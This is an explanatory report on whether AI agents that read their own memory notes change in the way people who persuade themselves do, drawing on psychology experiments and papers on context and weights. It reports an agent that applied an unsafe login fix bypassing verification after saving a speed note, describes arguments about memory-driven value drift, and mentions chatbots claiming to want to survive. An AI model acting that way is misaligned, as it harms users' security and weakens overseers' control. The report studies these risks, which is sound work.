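# How far human self-persuasion explains AI agents that read their own notes: context conditioning versus lasting attitude change

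## People who persuade themselves and agents that read their own notes

In self-persuasion, people change their own attitudes by working out arguments or by acting in a certain way, without anyone else arguing the case to them. An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, which others infer from what the person says and does. Laboratory studies usually use an essay. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees agrees to write the best case she can for raising them. Asked later for her own opinion, she gives one closer to the essay than to her earlier view, and such changes can last.

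AI agents can now do something that looks similar. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Many agents write notes while they work and read them when they start the next job. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon doing small chores for an impatient user and saves the line "I value speed over checking". The next day, it reads that line and approves a payment it would otherwise have questioned.

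The student and the agent each write a text and then behave in line with it, but this similarity does not establish that the agent has persuaded itself. For an agent, the counterpart of an attitude is a value, meaning a disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations. The word implies nothing about experience. It is unclear whether reading the note gives the agent a new value or only steers its output while the note is in its context. A further question arises when developers train the model on such text.

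The line about speed is made up, but an experiment produced a similar one. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete a helper script and to put speed first while doing so. The model saved a note that included "User values speed — prefers fast execution over extra confirmation steps". In a fresh session, it was given a login system that kept failing and a suggested fix that would let people in without verification whenever the identity service timed out. The agent applied the fix in all 10 runs with the note loaded and in none of the 10 without it. In the runs with the note, it never opened the configuration that would have revealed the danger.

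That note describes the user, though. The student's own view of tuition fees changed, whereas Claude may only have been doing what it thought the user wanted. Other notes describe the agent itself. For example, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starter file for an open-source personal assistant, sets out the agent's personality and principles in the second person. The agent is invited to update the file as it learns who it is, but must tell the user about any change.

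### Two explanations of self-persuasion

According to cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and they relieve it by changing one of them. The student cannot unwrite the essay, so she changes her opinion of tuition fees.

According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed a decade later as an alternative, people with weak or vague attitudes infer what they think from what they have done, much as an outside observer would. The student notices that she argued for higher fees without being forced to, and concludes that she must be somewhat in favour.

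Self-perception theory applies to AI agents more easily than dissonance theory does. Dissonance requires an unpleasant state that drives the change in attitude, and it is unclear what would play that role in a language model. Self-perception requires only a record of past behavior and an inference from it, and an agent that reads its own notes has the record and can make the inference. But Bem's student keeps her attitude after she leaves the room, while what the agent keeps depends on how the software around it handles memory.

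### Weights, context and the two routes

A language model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, to turn input into output. Its input is the text in its context window, which is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the data used in training. A session is one run of an agent. The agent's context is empty at the start of a session, except for anything someone has arranged to load. A self-written note is text that an agent saves in one session and the software loads into its context in a later one.

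In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given the context c and the weights θ. If the architecture stays the same, past experience can influence later behaviour only through c or θ. Adding text to the context takes no training and works on the next task, but the window has limited room for memories, and the model has to process the text again each time. A change to the weights persists without taking up room in the window, but making it takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can damage performance on others.

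Context conditioning occurs when text in a model's context window changes its output while its weights stay the same. The effect can be large, so a big shift in a model's behaviour doesn't show that its weights have changed. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. Replaying the model's own earlier attempts in its context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing the weights. Adding reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, raised it to 51.6%.

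The phrase "continual learning" now covers both routes. It used to mean updating a model's weights on one task after another without erasing earlier skills, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to memory files, skill libraries and other material outside the model. The comparison with people depends on the difference between the routes, so in this report "continual learning" means learning through the weights after deployment unless the sentence names text-based memory.

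In early 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, developers froze the weights of frontier models at deployment, so ordinary use, such as praising a model in a chat, did not change them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from the same period, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones and rely on diaries and notebooks. The comparison describes the mechanics well, but it leaves open whether a notebook that a patient rereads every morning for years might eventually count as part of her character.

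### How deployed agents store and reload notes

As of late 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, starts every session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and "auto memory", which the model writes for itself. Auto memory is on by default when the agent runs on the user's own machine. At the start of every conversation, the agent loads the auto memory index, a plain text file called MEMORY.md, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The model keeps longer notes in separate topic files, which it opens when it needs them.

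The four types of notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved ways of working, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. None concerns the agent's own values, so a note like the one in the login case is much closer to normal use than "I value speed over checking" would be. Anthropic warns that the model treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so a note makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

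Notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them, while Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period. A note can therefore remain after the transcript of the conversation behind it is gone, and a later session may be unable to find out what the user asked for.

Developers who build their own agents can use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets a model create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else, so the agent doesn't have to decide for itself to reread its notes.

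Other companies' systems differ in whether the agent itself writes the notes it reads. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a background process waits until a conversation has gone idle, turns the useful parts into files and injects them into future sessions. The feature was off by default in May 2026. Users can assign the extraction to a different model, according to the settings in OpenAI's *Memories*. The agent then reads notes that another model wrote about its work, which has no equivalent in the essay experiment.

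Most of these systems leave the weights unchanged, but a saved note could still help shape the weights of a later model. OpenAI's *Chronicle* documents a feature that builds memories from the user's screen, and the company may use the contents of those memories to improve its models if the user's settings permit.

### Four tests of lasting change

Claims that a person or an agent has "really" changed tend to run together several things that one can check separately.

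The most direct check is to remove the text and see whether the behaviour stays. This is easy with an agent, because the experimenter can delete the file. Psychologists can't erase a person's memory of writing an essay, so they wait days or weeks and ask for her opinion again. This is a weaker check, because she may still remember the essay at the retest and infer her opinion from it again, as Bem's theory would predict.

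A change may also transfer to situations the text does not mention. Someone who has argued herself into supporting higher tuition fees might view road tolls more favourably, and an agent with a note about deleting files quickly might hurry through a medical form.

A settled attitude should also hold up, at least for a while, against a good counterargument or a request to behave differently. Finally, the change should show in actions as well as statements. An agent asked whether it values speed can answer "yes" by repeating a line from its notes, and that answer is weak evidence of what it will do with a payment order.

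A shift can pass one of these tests and fail another because they measure different parts of the process. In the login case, the note did not mention logins or security, yet it altered what the agent did there, so the shift passed the tests of transfer and action. It failed the removal test. Liang and colleagues used the same weights with and without the note, so their ten runs without it also show how the agent would behave after someone deleted it. The unsafe action never occurred in those runs. Training might produce the reverse pattern, a habit that persists without a note but appears only in tasks that closely resemble the training text.

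Resistance to challenge is especially easy to misread in agents. While a note is in the context window, the model processes it again with every reply, so an agent may return to the same position throughout a long argument and look convinced. If the position disappears when the note is removed, the resistance came from the note. A person's opinion can mislead in a different way, lasting for months only because nobody has disputed it and then collapsing at the first objection.

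Removing the notes distinguishes context conditioning from a change in the model. The other three tests indicate how broad and firm a disposition is, and a habit that survived removal but failed all three could hardly be called a value.

### Measuring what remains

A removal test measures behaviour three times: before the text is there, while it is present and after it has gone. The residual share is the fraction of the shift that remains at the end:

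residual share = (behaviour after removal − baseline) ÷ (behaviour with the text − baseline)

Suppose an agent skips a safety check in 10% of tasks. With a note favouring speed in its context, it skips the check in 70%. The experimenter then deletes the note and starts a new session, and the rate returns to 10%. The residual share, meaning the fraction of the increase that remains without the note, is (10 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10) = 0, so the whole increase was context conditioning.

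Now suppose that developers train the model on the note, then test it with nothing in the context, and the rate is 0.46. The residual share is (0.46 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.6, so three fifths of the shift no longer depends on having the note in the context. Context distillation aims for a share of 1 by training a model to answer without a text in its context as it does with that text present.

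The measure needs many runs. Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting that minimises randomness, so a single run before and after deletion proves very little. In the invented example, 100 runs per condition would give the share of 0.6 a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. With ten runs per condition, the margin would be about 0.6, and the same result would be consistent with anything from no lasting effect to complete retention. The share also becomes unstable when the text had little initial effect, because the divisor is then close to zero. The three underlying rates belong beside the share in any report of results.

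An experimenter also has to remove the notes completely. In Claude Code, deleting a line from MEMORY.md does not delete the topic file it points to, and the model may already have written the same idea into other notes. In the Hermes agent, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the software assembles the context when a session starts, so an edit to the agent's personality file has no effect until the user restarts. An experimenter who overlooked either point would still see the old behaviour and could mistake the effect of leftover text for a lasting change in the model.

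## Can a note change a model whose weights stay fixed?

A model with frozen weights keeps nothing from the notes it reads, whatever they contain. This is true of the model but not necessarily of the agent, which also includes the files that the model reads and writes.

### Why behaviour returns to baseline

Let n be the note, θ the weights, and x everything else in the context window, such as standing instructions and the user's request. The model produces an output y with probability p_θ(y | n, x), so two runs with the same weights and context draw from the same distribution.

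As the model reads the note, it computes many intermediate numbers, which influence each word it then writes. The software stores none of them in θ and discards them when the session ends.

If someone then deletes the note and opens a new session with the same x, the output follows p_θ(y | x), just as it did before anyone wrote the note, because neither θ nor x has changed. The residual share is therefore 0 by construction, however large the note's effect was while it was there.

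A removal test on a frozen model is therefore mainly a check on the experiment. If the old behaviour persists after deletion more than chance would explain, either the weights have changed, perhaps because the company replaced the model with a newer version, or x was different. In the login case, the ten runs without the note could have exposed a leftover file, but not a lasting change in the model, because its weights were fixed.

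Differences in x are easy to miss. An agent with a note favouring speed might remove the safety checks from a script. After someone deletes the note, the agent opens that script, finds no checks and writes its next script the same way. Its behaviour does not return to baseline because the edited script is still in the project folder, even though the model itself has retained nothing.

The derivation also has no term for who wrote the note. If a user had typed "I value speed over checking" into the file, the model would respond exactly as it would if it had written the same line in an earlier session. A label such as "written by you" could change the response, but only because it is more text for the model to read. Authorship matters a great deal for the student who argued for higher tuition fees, because reading someone else's essay would be ordinary persuasion.

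### Context as evidence

None of this explains why a single line can change behaviour so much while it is loaded. In one account, a model learns many patterns of writing during training, for example how a cautious engineer or a narcissist answers questions, and the context serves as evidence about which pattern applies. Researchers call these patterns latent concepts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended this Bayesian account to activation steering, in which engineers push a model towards a trait by adding a vector to the numbers that pass between its layers. Their formula for a concept c is:

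log o(c | context) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of c, meaning the probability that c applies divided by the probability that it does not. On the right, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples of c in the context. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to a model's answers, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. Because α lies between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before.

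With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model without examples or steering shows the trait about 2% of the time. Four examples raise this to 12%, sixteen to 50% and thirty-six to 88%. Steering with a·m = 2 would cut the number of examples needed to reach 50% from sixteen to four. Near 50%, a little more text can change behaviour a lot, so a large shift after a short note is weak evidence of how deep the change goes.

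Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and put up to 128 answered questions in the context. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. The examples were formatted as a chat in which the assistant had already answered in character. This resembles Bem's self-perception, because the model continued in line with a record of answers that appeared to be its own, although the experimenters had supplied them.

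In this formula, a note adds evidence, and deleting the note removes that evidence. Steering shifts what Bigelow and colleagues call the model's prior belief, but only while engineers apply it. The constant b depends on training, and adding examples doesn't change it, so a lasting change in the model would have to change b.

The formula is a limited guide to notes. It describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and it covers only concepts that are either present or absent. In some models, steering had no clear effect. A note such as "I value speed over checking" is a statement rather than a series of examples, so it has no obvious value of N.

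### Context as a temporary weight update

In *Learning without training*, Google researchers Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer block, the unit from which most language models are built, gives the same output with a context and its ordinary weights as it does with no context and slightly different weights. This result can seem to contradict the return to baseline.

The block begins with an attention layer, which gathers information from the context into a vector for the current token, a token being a word or part of a word. Call this vector a without the note and aₙ with it. The next layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W. In the simplest version of the result, the change to W that stands in for the note is:

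ΔW = W(aₙ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying the altered matrix by a gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(aₙ − a) = Waₙ. The altered weights therefore produce the same output without the note as the original weights produce with it.

Reading a note does not rewrite the weights. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never carries it out. The update depends on a, which differs from token to token, so each new token requires a new ΔW. The researchers also show that the updates from successive pieces of context can be written as gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model, but they acknowledge that any series of added updates can be written that way. Their better evidence for a link with learning comes from small models that they trained to fit straight-line relationships. In those models, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as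 fine-tuning on the same examples.

The equivalence holds for modern language models too. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every token position and to later blocks, and checked it on small regression models. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other widely used models. They asked Gemma 3 1B for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the request and calculated new weights for each token. At high numerical precision, the altered model chose the same token as the original at every step. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that this does not show that a model learns from its context this way.

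Making such an update permanent takes a further step. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) computed the temporary updates for a set of examples, fitted one fixed update to all of them and added it to the weights of Gemma 3 1B. On sums and products, the altered model scored 100% without the instruction, the same as the original model with it. On naming capital cities, the altered model scored 47.6% without the instruction, while the original scored 79.0% with it. The method could also teach the model an invented dictionary of 32 entries, with 91% accuracy, but the model did much worse when the questions had a different format from those used to compute the update.

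A change of this kind would survive the deletion of the note. Context distillation is meant to produce the same result through training. In both cases, someone has to make the change deliberately, and the capital-city and dictionary results show that the stored version can be less accurate and narrower than the text it replaces.

### The model and the whole agent

A note-taking agent consists of a model, its files and the software that loads them. In session t, the agent's output y follows p_θ(y | nₜ, xₜ), where θ is the model's weights, nₜ is the notes at the start of the session and xₜ is the session's other input. What the agent then writes helps determine nₜ₊₁, the notes for the next session. The agent's behaviour can therefore change a lot over many sessions even though θ stays fixed.

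Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent's state into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. In an ordinary agent with frozen weights, only the self-description and the memory can change. Claims about lasting change come out differently for the model and for the agent as a whole:

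| Claim | Model alone | Model plus files |
|---|---|---|
| A note from last week can affect a session today | No | Yes, if the software loads it |
| Deleting the note removes its influence | Yes, because none remains in the weights | Only if no other file carries that influence |
| Two copies with the same weights can have different dispositions | No | Yes, if their notes differ |
| Reading the note every day strengthens its effect | No | Only if the agent writes more text because of it |

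The same model can serve many users at once, each with separate notes, so it can be part of both a hasty agent and a careful one. A developer who inspected the weights would find nothing to explain the difference, but a user whose agent has become hastier over a month would still be right that something has changed.

### Otto's notebook

Which of the two columns matters for questions about values depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought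 about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto except that his notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and on their view his belief differs from Otto's although his brain does not. By the same reasoning, two agents with the same weights but different notes would have different beliefs.

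If this is right, the removal test shows where a disposition is stored, but not whether the agent really had it. Taking away Otto's notebook would be like damaging Inga's memory, and nobody would conclude from her amnesia that she had never believed anything about the museum.

Clark and Chalmers count only some writing as part of a mind. In their example, Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information, automatically endorses what he reads, and consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. Claude Code's memory index meets the first two conditions well because it is always loaded, while the topic files meet them less well because the model has to choose to open them.

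Automatic endorsement is harder to establish because a model doesn't have to follow its notes, although the agent in the login case did every time. If we set consciousness aside, past endorsement is more plausible when the agent wrote the note itself than when a second model extracted it from the agent's conversations, as can happen in Codex.

One objection is that a notebook is too easy to lose, and that the real mind is only what a person can bring to any situation. Clark and Chalmers reply that reliable access is enough, and that brains also lose abilities for a while, in sleep or when drunk. An agent's access to its notes is only as reliable as its software and settings, so whether the notes count as part of its mind differs between deployments.

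The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim that tools such as a calculator can be part of a person's thinking. Extending the argument from beliefs to values is a further step. The museum's address answers one question, whereas a value has to guide choices across many situations. The line "I value speed over checking" does not specify which checks to skip or how much risk to accept. The weights supply those details each time, so another model with the same file might behave quite differently. If the agent has this value at all, the value depends on both the file and the weights.

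Tallam reaches a related view by considering how to oversee agents. People can describe themselves differently without changing much, but when software loads a self-description such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md into every interaction, an edit can change behaviour at once. Tallam therefore compares the file to a constitution, but notes that written instructions do not usually override deeply trained safety behaviour, which limits the comparison. The file is easy to restore, but this may not fully reverse the effects of an edit. In a small experiment, putting back the original self-description did not fully restore the original behaviour while memories from the edited period remained. This is consistent with the return-to-baseline argument, since the rest of the context still differed.

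### Beliefs that redirect fixed values

A note can change what an agent does without mentioning the agent's values, as in the login case. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that remembered beliefs could do this on a much larger scale, because beliefs determine how an agent applies its values.

In decision theory, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected value, Σ P(s | n) U(a, s), where P(s | n) is the probability that the world is in state s given the note n, and U(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state. A note can change P without changing U. Suppose installing a software fix is worth 10 if the fix is safe and −100 if it isn't, and waiting is worth 0. At an 85% chance of safety, installing is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so the agent waits. A note recording that this team's fixes have always worked might raise the chance to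 95%. Installing is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the agent installs the fix. Language models do not literally calculate such sums, but the example shows how behavior can reverse while values stay the same.

In Herd's own example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same values to many more beings. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

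The example does not fit the formula neatly. Whether a fix is safe is a fact about the world, but who counts as a person partly determines whose interests U covers. An agent that changed its answer about who counts as a person would have changed something close to a value, even if its developers could truthfully say they had not altered its training. The new disposition would probably transfer widely and show in the agent's actions. With frozen weights, it would still disappear if someone deleted the saved conclusion and everything that followed from it.

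Herd offers little direct evidence that agents drift in this way. The essay mentions reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, and of models making radical statements in long conversations with each other, but Herd had not examined these reports closely. One premise has become stronger since April 2025, when Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Claude Code now writes its own long-term notes by default.

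It would be difficult to keep the risky conclusions out of an agent's notes. An agent needs to remember where a company files its reports, and the same mechanism would store a conclusion about who counts as a person. Herd also expects that an agent that reflects on its notes might make its values more consistent, and thinks the end point is hard to predict. This could happen even if the model's weights are frozen, because each session can build on the conclusions that the last one saved.

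### Attitudes made on the spot

The contrast between conditioning and real change assumes that people have attitudes in some firmer sense than an agent with a note does. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz doubts this. In *Attitude Construction* (2007), he argues that people form evaluations when they need them, from whatever information comes to mind. Their opinions look stable when similar information comes to mind each time. Wilson and Hodges, who took a similar position in 1992, called the traditional view the "file-drawer" model because it implies that people look up stored evaluations.

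In Schwarz's view, the student and the agent are more alike than they first seemed. When someone asks the student about tuition fees a week later, the arguments from her essay come to mind easily and she builds an opinion from them, much as the agent builds its response from the note.

Part of Schwarz's evidence comes from tests meant to bypass deliberate answers and measure people's true attitudes. In one experiment, the same photographs of Black faces drew more negative automatic reactions with a street in the background than with a church. Researchers also expected context to influence people with strong attitudes less, but repeated experiments failed to find this.

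Wilson and colleagues found that writing an essay to justify an attitude can make that attitude a worse predictor of later behaviour. According to Schwarz, this happens because writing brings up considerations that are absent when the person acts. An opinion given just after writing an essay may therefore be a poor guide to what the person will do.

Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, defends the idea that attitudes are stored in memory. In his model, an attitude is a link between an object and an evaluation, and links vary in strength. Many people link cockroaches with disgust so strongly that they feel it whether they want to or not. An unfamiliar object may have no link at all. Eagly and Chaiken, whom Schwarz quotes, also accept that context affects every expressed judgment, but hold that the judgments vary around an average set by a lasting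 inner tendency.

Schwarz concludes that no experiment can decide the matter, since both sides can explain stability as well as change. He prefers his own view because it assumes less. *Contextualized Attitude Change*, by Gawronski, Rydell and colleagues, reviews research that suggests something in between, where a change of attitude can be limited to the context in which a person learned the new information. This looks rather like a note that affects a model only in the sessions that load it.

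If Schwarz is right, people construct their evaluations from the material at hand, so it makes little sense to fault an agent for doing the same. But a person carries that material in memory, and according to Schwarz, each use makes it easier to recall, so repeated judgments tend to perpetuate themselves. A model with fixed weights responds to a note the thousandth time as it did the first. The agent as a whole, which includes its files, would come closest to the human effect by copying the note into more of them. On Fazio's view the gap is wider, because a strong attitude comes to mind as soon as a person encounters its object. For an agent to show a disposition without any software loading a file, that disposition would have to be in the weights.

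## Experiments on people: how long self-persuasion lasts

A model with fixed weights keeps nothing once its notes are gone, so the comparison with people depends on how much of their attitude change lasts. Most experiments ended too soon to tell, because psychologists usually measured the new opinion within minutes, while the participant still had the essay or the choice fresh in mind. Only a handful waited weeks or longer, and most of those were small.

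### The founding experiments

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King put male college students into groups of three. Each student gave an informal talk from an outline, arguing for a view he did not hold, while the other two listened. Speakers changed their opinions more than listeners did on two of the three topics, the future of cinemas and the supply of meat, but not on the third, a cure for the common cold. The listeners had heard the same arguments, so something about producing them seemed to matter.

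Five years later, Festinger and James Carlsmith had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Soon afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate the tasks honestly on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was +1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 among students who had told no lie, with 20 students in each group. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie, whereas the students paid $1 had to change their opinion instead. Bem's theory predicts the same result, because an observer would conclude that someone who praises a task for $1 probably means it.

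Neither team went back to the students weeks later. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) note in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* that most dissonance research has had no delay between the behaviour and the measurement.

### Studies that waited

In one of the best-known delayed tests, published in 1963, Aronson and Carlsmith told preschool children not to play with a toy they liked, threatened them either mildly or severely, and left the room. No child touched the toy. Afterwards, according to the textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, the mildly threatened children liked it less than they had at the start. A severe threat is enough to explain leaving a toy alone, but a child who obeys a mild one has less reason to and may conclude that the toy isn't much fun.

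Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested whether this would affect what children did later. Boys who had resisted playing with an attractive robot under threat got a second chance several weeks later, with the threat withdrawn. At least two thirds of the severely threatened boys played with it, compared with roughly a third of the others. A different adult ran the second session, so fear of the first experimenter is an unlikely explanation. Among boys who had heard the same threats but had never been left alone with the robot, the strength of the threat made no difference, which suggests that the effect came from resisting temptation.

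The longest follow-up of behaviour was in a study of smoking. Janis and Leon Mann recruited 26 young women who smoked. Some acted out a visit to a doctor, played by the experimenter, who told them they had lung cancer. The others listened to a recording of such a session. The role-players cut their smoking by an average of 10.5 cigarettes a day, and the listeners by 4.8. After 18 months, the role-players still reported the larger reduction. The sample was small, and the researchers relied on the women's own reports. The role-play was also only partly self-persuasion, because the experimenter supplied the diagnosis and much of the bad news.

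In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, students read an ambiguous description of a man and summarised it for someone who either liked or disliked him. They slanted their summaries to suit the reader. Later, their own memory of the description and their liking for the man had moved towards what they had written, an effect psychologists call "saying is believing". The shift was still there about two weeks afterwards.

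Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) point out that the bias disappeared when students expected to write a summary but never did, so knowing the reader's opinion was not enough to produce it. They suggest that people adopt the slanted version when they feel they share a view of the world with the audience. In their experiments, the bias appeared when German students wrote for a German reader but not when they wrote for a Turkish one. An agent that summarises a session for an impatient user might slant its notes in much the same way. But the students still had some memory of the original description, which the summary distorted, whereas an agent whose transcript has expired has only the summary.

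There is little direct evidence on how long attitude change lasts in the essay experiment. Higgins, Frederick Rhodewalt and Mark Zanna found in 1979 that when people's attitudes changed after they acted against their own views, the change was still present two weeks later. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) cites that study and Freedman's as evidence of long-term effects, but lists Aronson and Carlsmith's toy experiment as an exception.

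### Does self-persuasion outlast ordinary persuasion?

In *The Power of Self-Persuasion* (1999), Aronson argued that self-persuasion lasts longer than direct persuasion. In his account, advertisements and speeches often have small, short-lived effects, particularly on matters people care about. The audience knows that someone is trying to change its mind. People who persuade themselves believe that their reasons for changing came from within, so they have no outside source to discount later.

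A study that Aronson helped run shows why he preferred self-persuasion to information campaigns. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson et al., 1992) describes a survey in which 94% of 500 people favoured picking up litter, but only 2% picked up a piece the experimenter had left for them to find. The researchers approached female swimmers on their way to the showers at a campus pool and asked some of them to sign a public appeal for shorter showers and answer questions that reminded them of their own wasteful habits. These women showered for over a minute less than women nobody had approached. The researchers timed the showers on the same visit, so the study does not show how long the change lasted.

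Testing Aronson's claim requires a different kind of experiment, in which one group argues for a position, another hears the same arguments, and the researchers test both groups months later. The smoking study of 26 women comes closest. Janis and King compared arguing with listening, but they tested both groups right away.

Ordinary persuasion can also last. *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* describes four studies in which 208 students and 300 other adults read a persuasive message. Some expected to pass it on to other people. After two to five months, they had kept more of their attitude change than the control group had. Someone else had written the arguments, so a change can last even when people don't come up with the arguments themselves. Perhaps preparing to explain a message leads readers to think it through more thoroughly.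 If so, some of the durability that Aronson credits to self-persuasion would come from effort. Some persuasive messages even gain influence with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Aronson's. The effects of self-persuasion can last for weeks, and in one small study they lasted for 18 months, but nobody has shown that they generally last longer than the effects of persuasion by someone else.

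### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues ran the largest test of the essay experiment so far, with 4,898 students in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each group. Croyle and Cooper's result works out to a Cohen's d of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

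Most of the laboratories asked about tuition fees. One group of students wrote arguments for a rise after the experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse. A second group wrote arguments for a rise because the experimenter told them to. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a university committee to look into. The students had at most five minutes to write, then immediately rated their own agreement with higher fees from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

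| Group | Opinion after writing | Change from an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the rise, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote on other topics, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), but students who had argued for higher fees were more favourable to them than students who had written about something else (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and they held when the researchers left out students who had disobeyed the instructions.

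Writing the essay does change students' opinions, but much less than the early studies suggested. Support for the fee increase rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale among students who had not argued for it, and arguing for it added about another half point. On average, students who wrote the best case they could for higher fees still opposed them, but slightly less strongly.

The result for free choice is a serious problem for the version of dissonance theory that makes choice a necessary condition. Festinger's original theory was broader. Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Cooper were among those who later added the condition, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who received an instruction rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, against 6.50 for those who had the reminder. Defenders of the choice condition could reply that this gap is moderate,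 but it should still have produced some difference in attitudes if choice were as important as decades of research had assumed.

It is less clear why the essay had any effect. The students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort, as Festinger would expect and Bem would not. But those who felt worst changed their attitudes least, which is hard to explain if relieving the discomfort caused the change. The students may have found some of their own arguments convincing, which could happen without discomfort or freedom of choice.

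Some critics think the question needs evidence from outside the laboratory. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious groups whose prophecies failed. People in those situations have far more at stake than a student who spends five minutes writing a paragraph about fees, so a weak effect in the laboratory doesn't rule out a strong one outside it. However, researchers usually can't randomly assign people to join an army or a cult.

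### What a choice changes and what it reveals

A second large body of research concerns choices. In the magazine article *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger suggests that parents show a small child two equally attractive toys, let the child keep one, and ask which is better. Most children prefer the one they are keeping. In the laboratory version, which Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two that they like about equally, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen object usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call this "spreading" and for half a century took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

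Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading, a wider gap between the rankings of chosen and rejected options after a choice, can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Rankings are noisy, and a choice gives the researcher extra information about what a person liked all along.

Suppose 100 people rank print A seventh and print B ninth, but 70 of them actually prefer A by five places and the other 30 prefer B by five places. Everyone chooses the print they prefer, and their second ranking matches their true preferences. For the 70 who choose A, its lead grows from two places to five, a spread of 3. For the 30 who choose B, it moves from two places behind to five ahead, a spread of 7. The average spread is (70 × 3 + 30 × 7) ÷ 100 = 4.2 places, although nobody has changed their mind.

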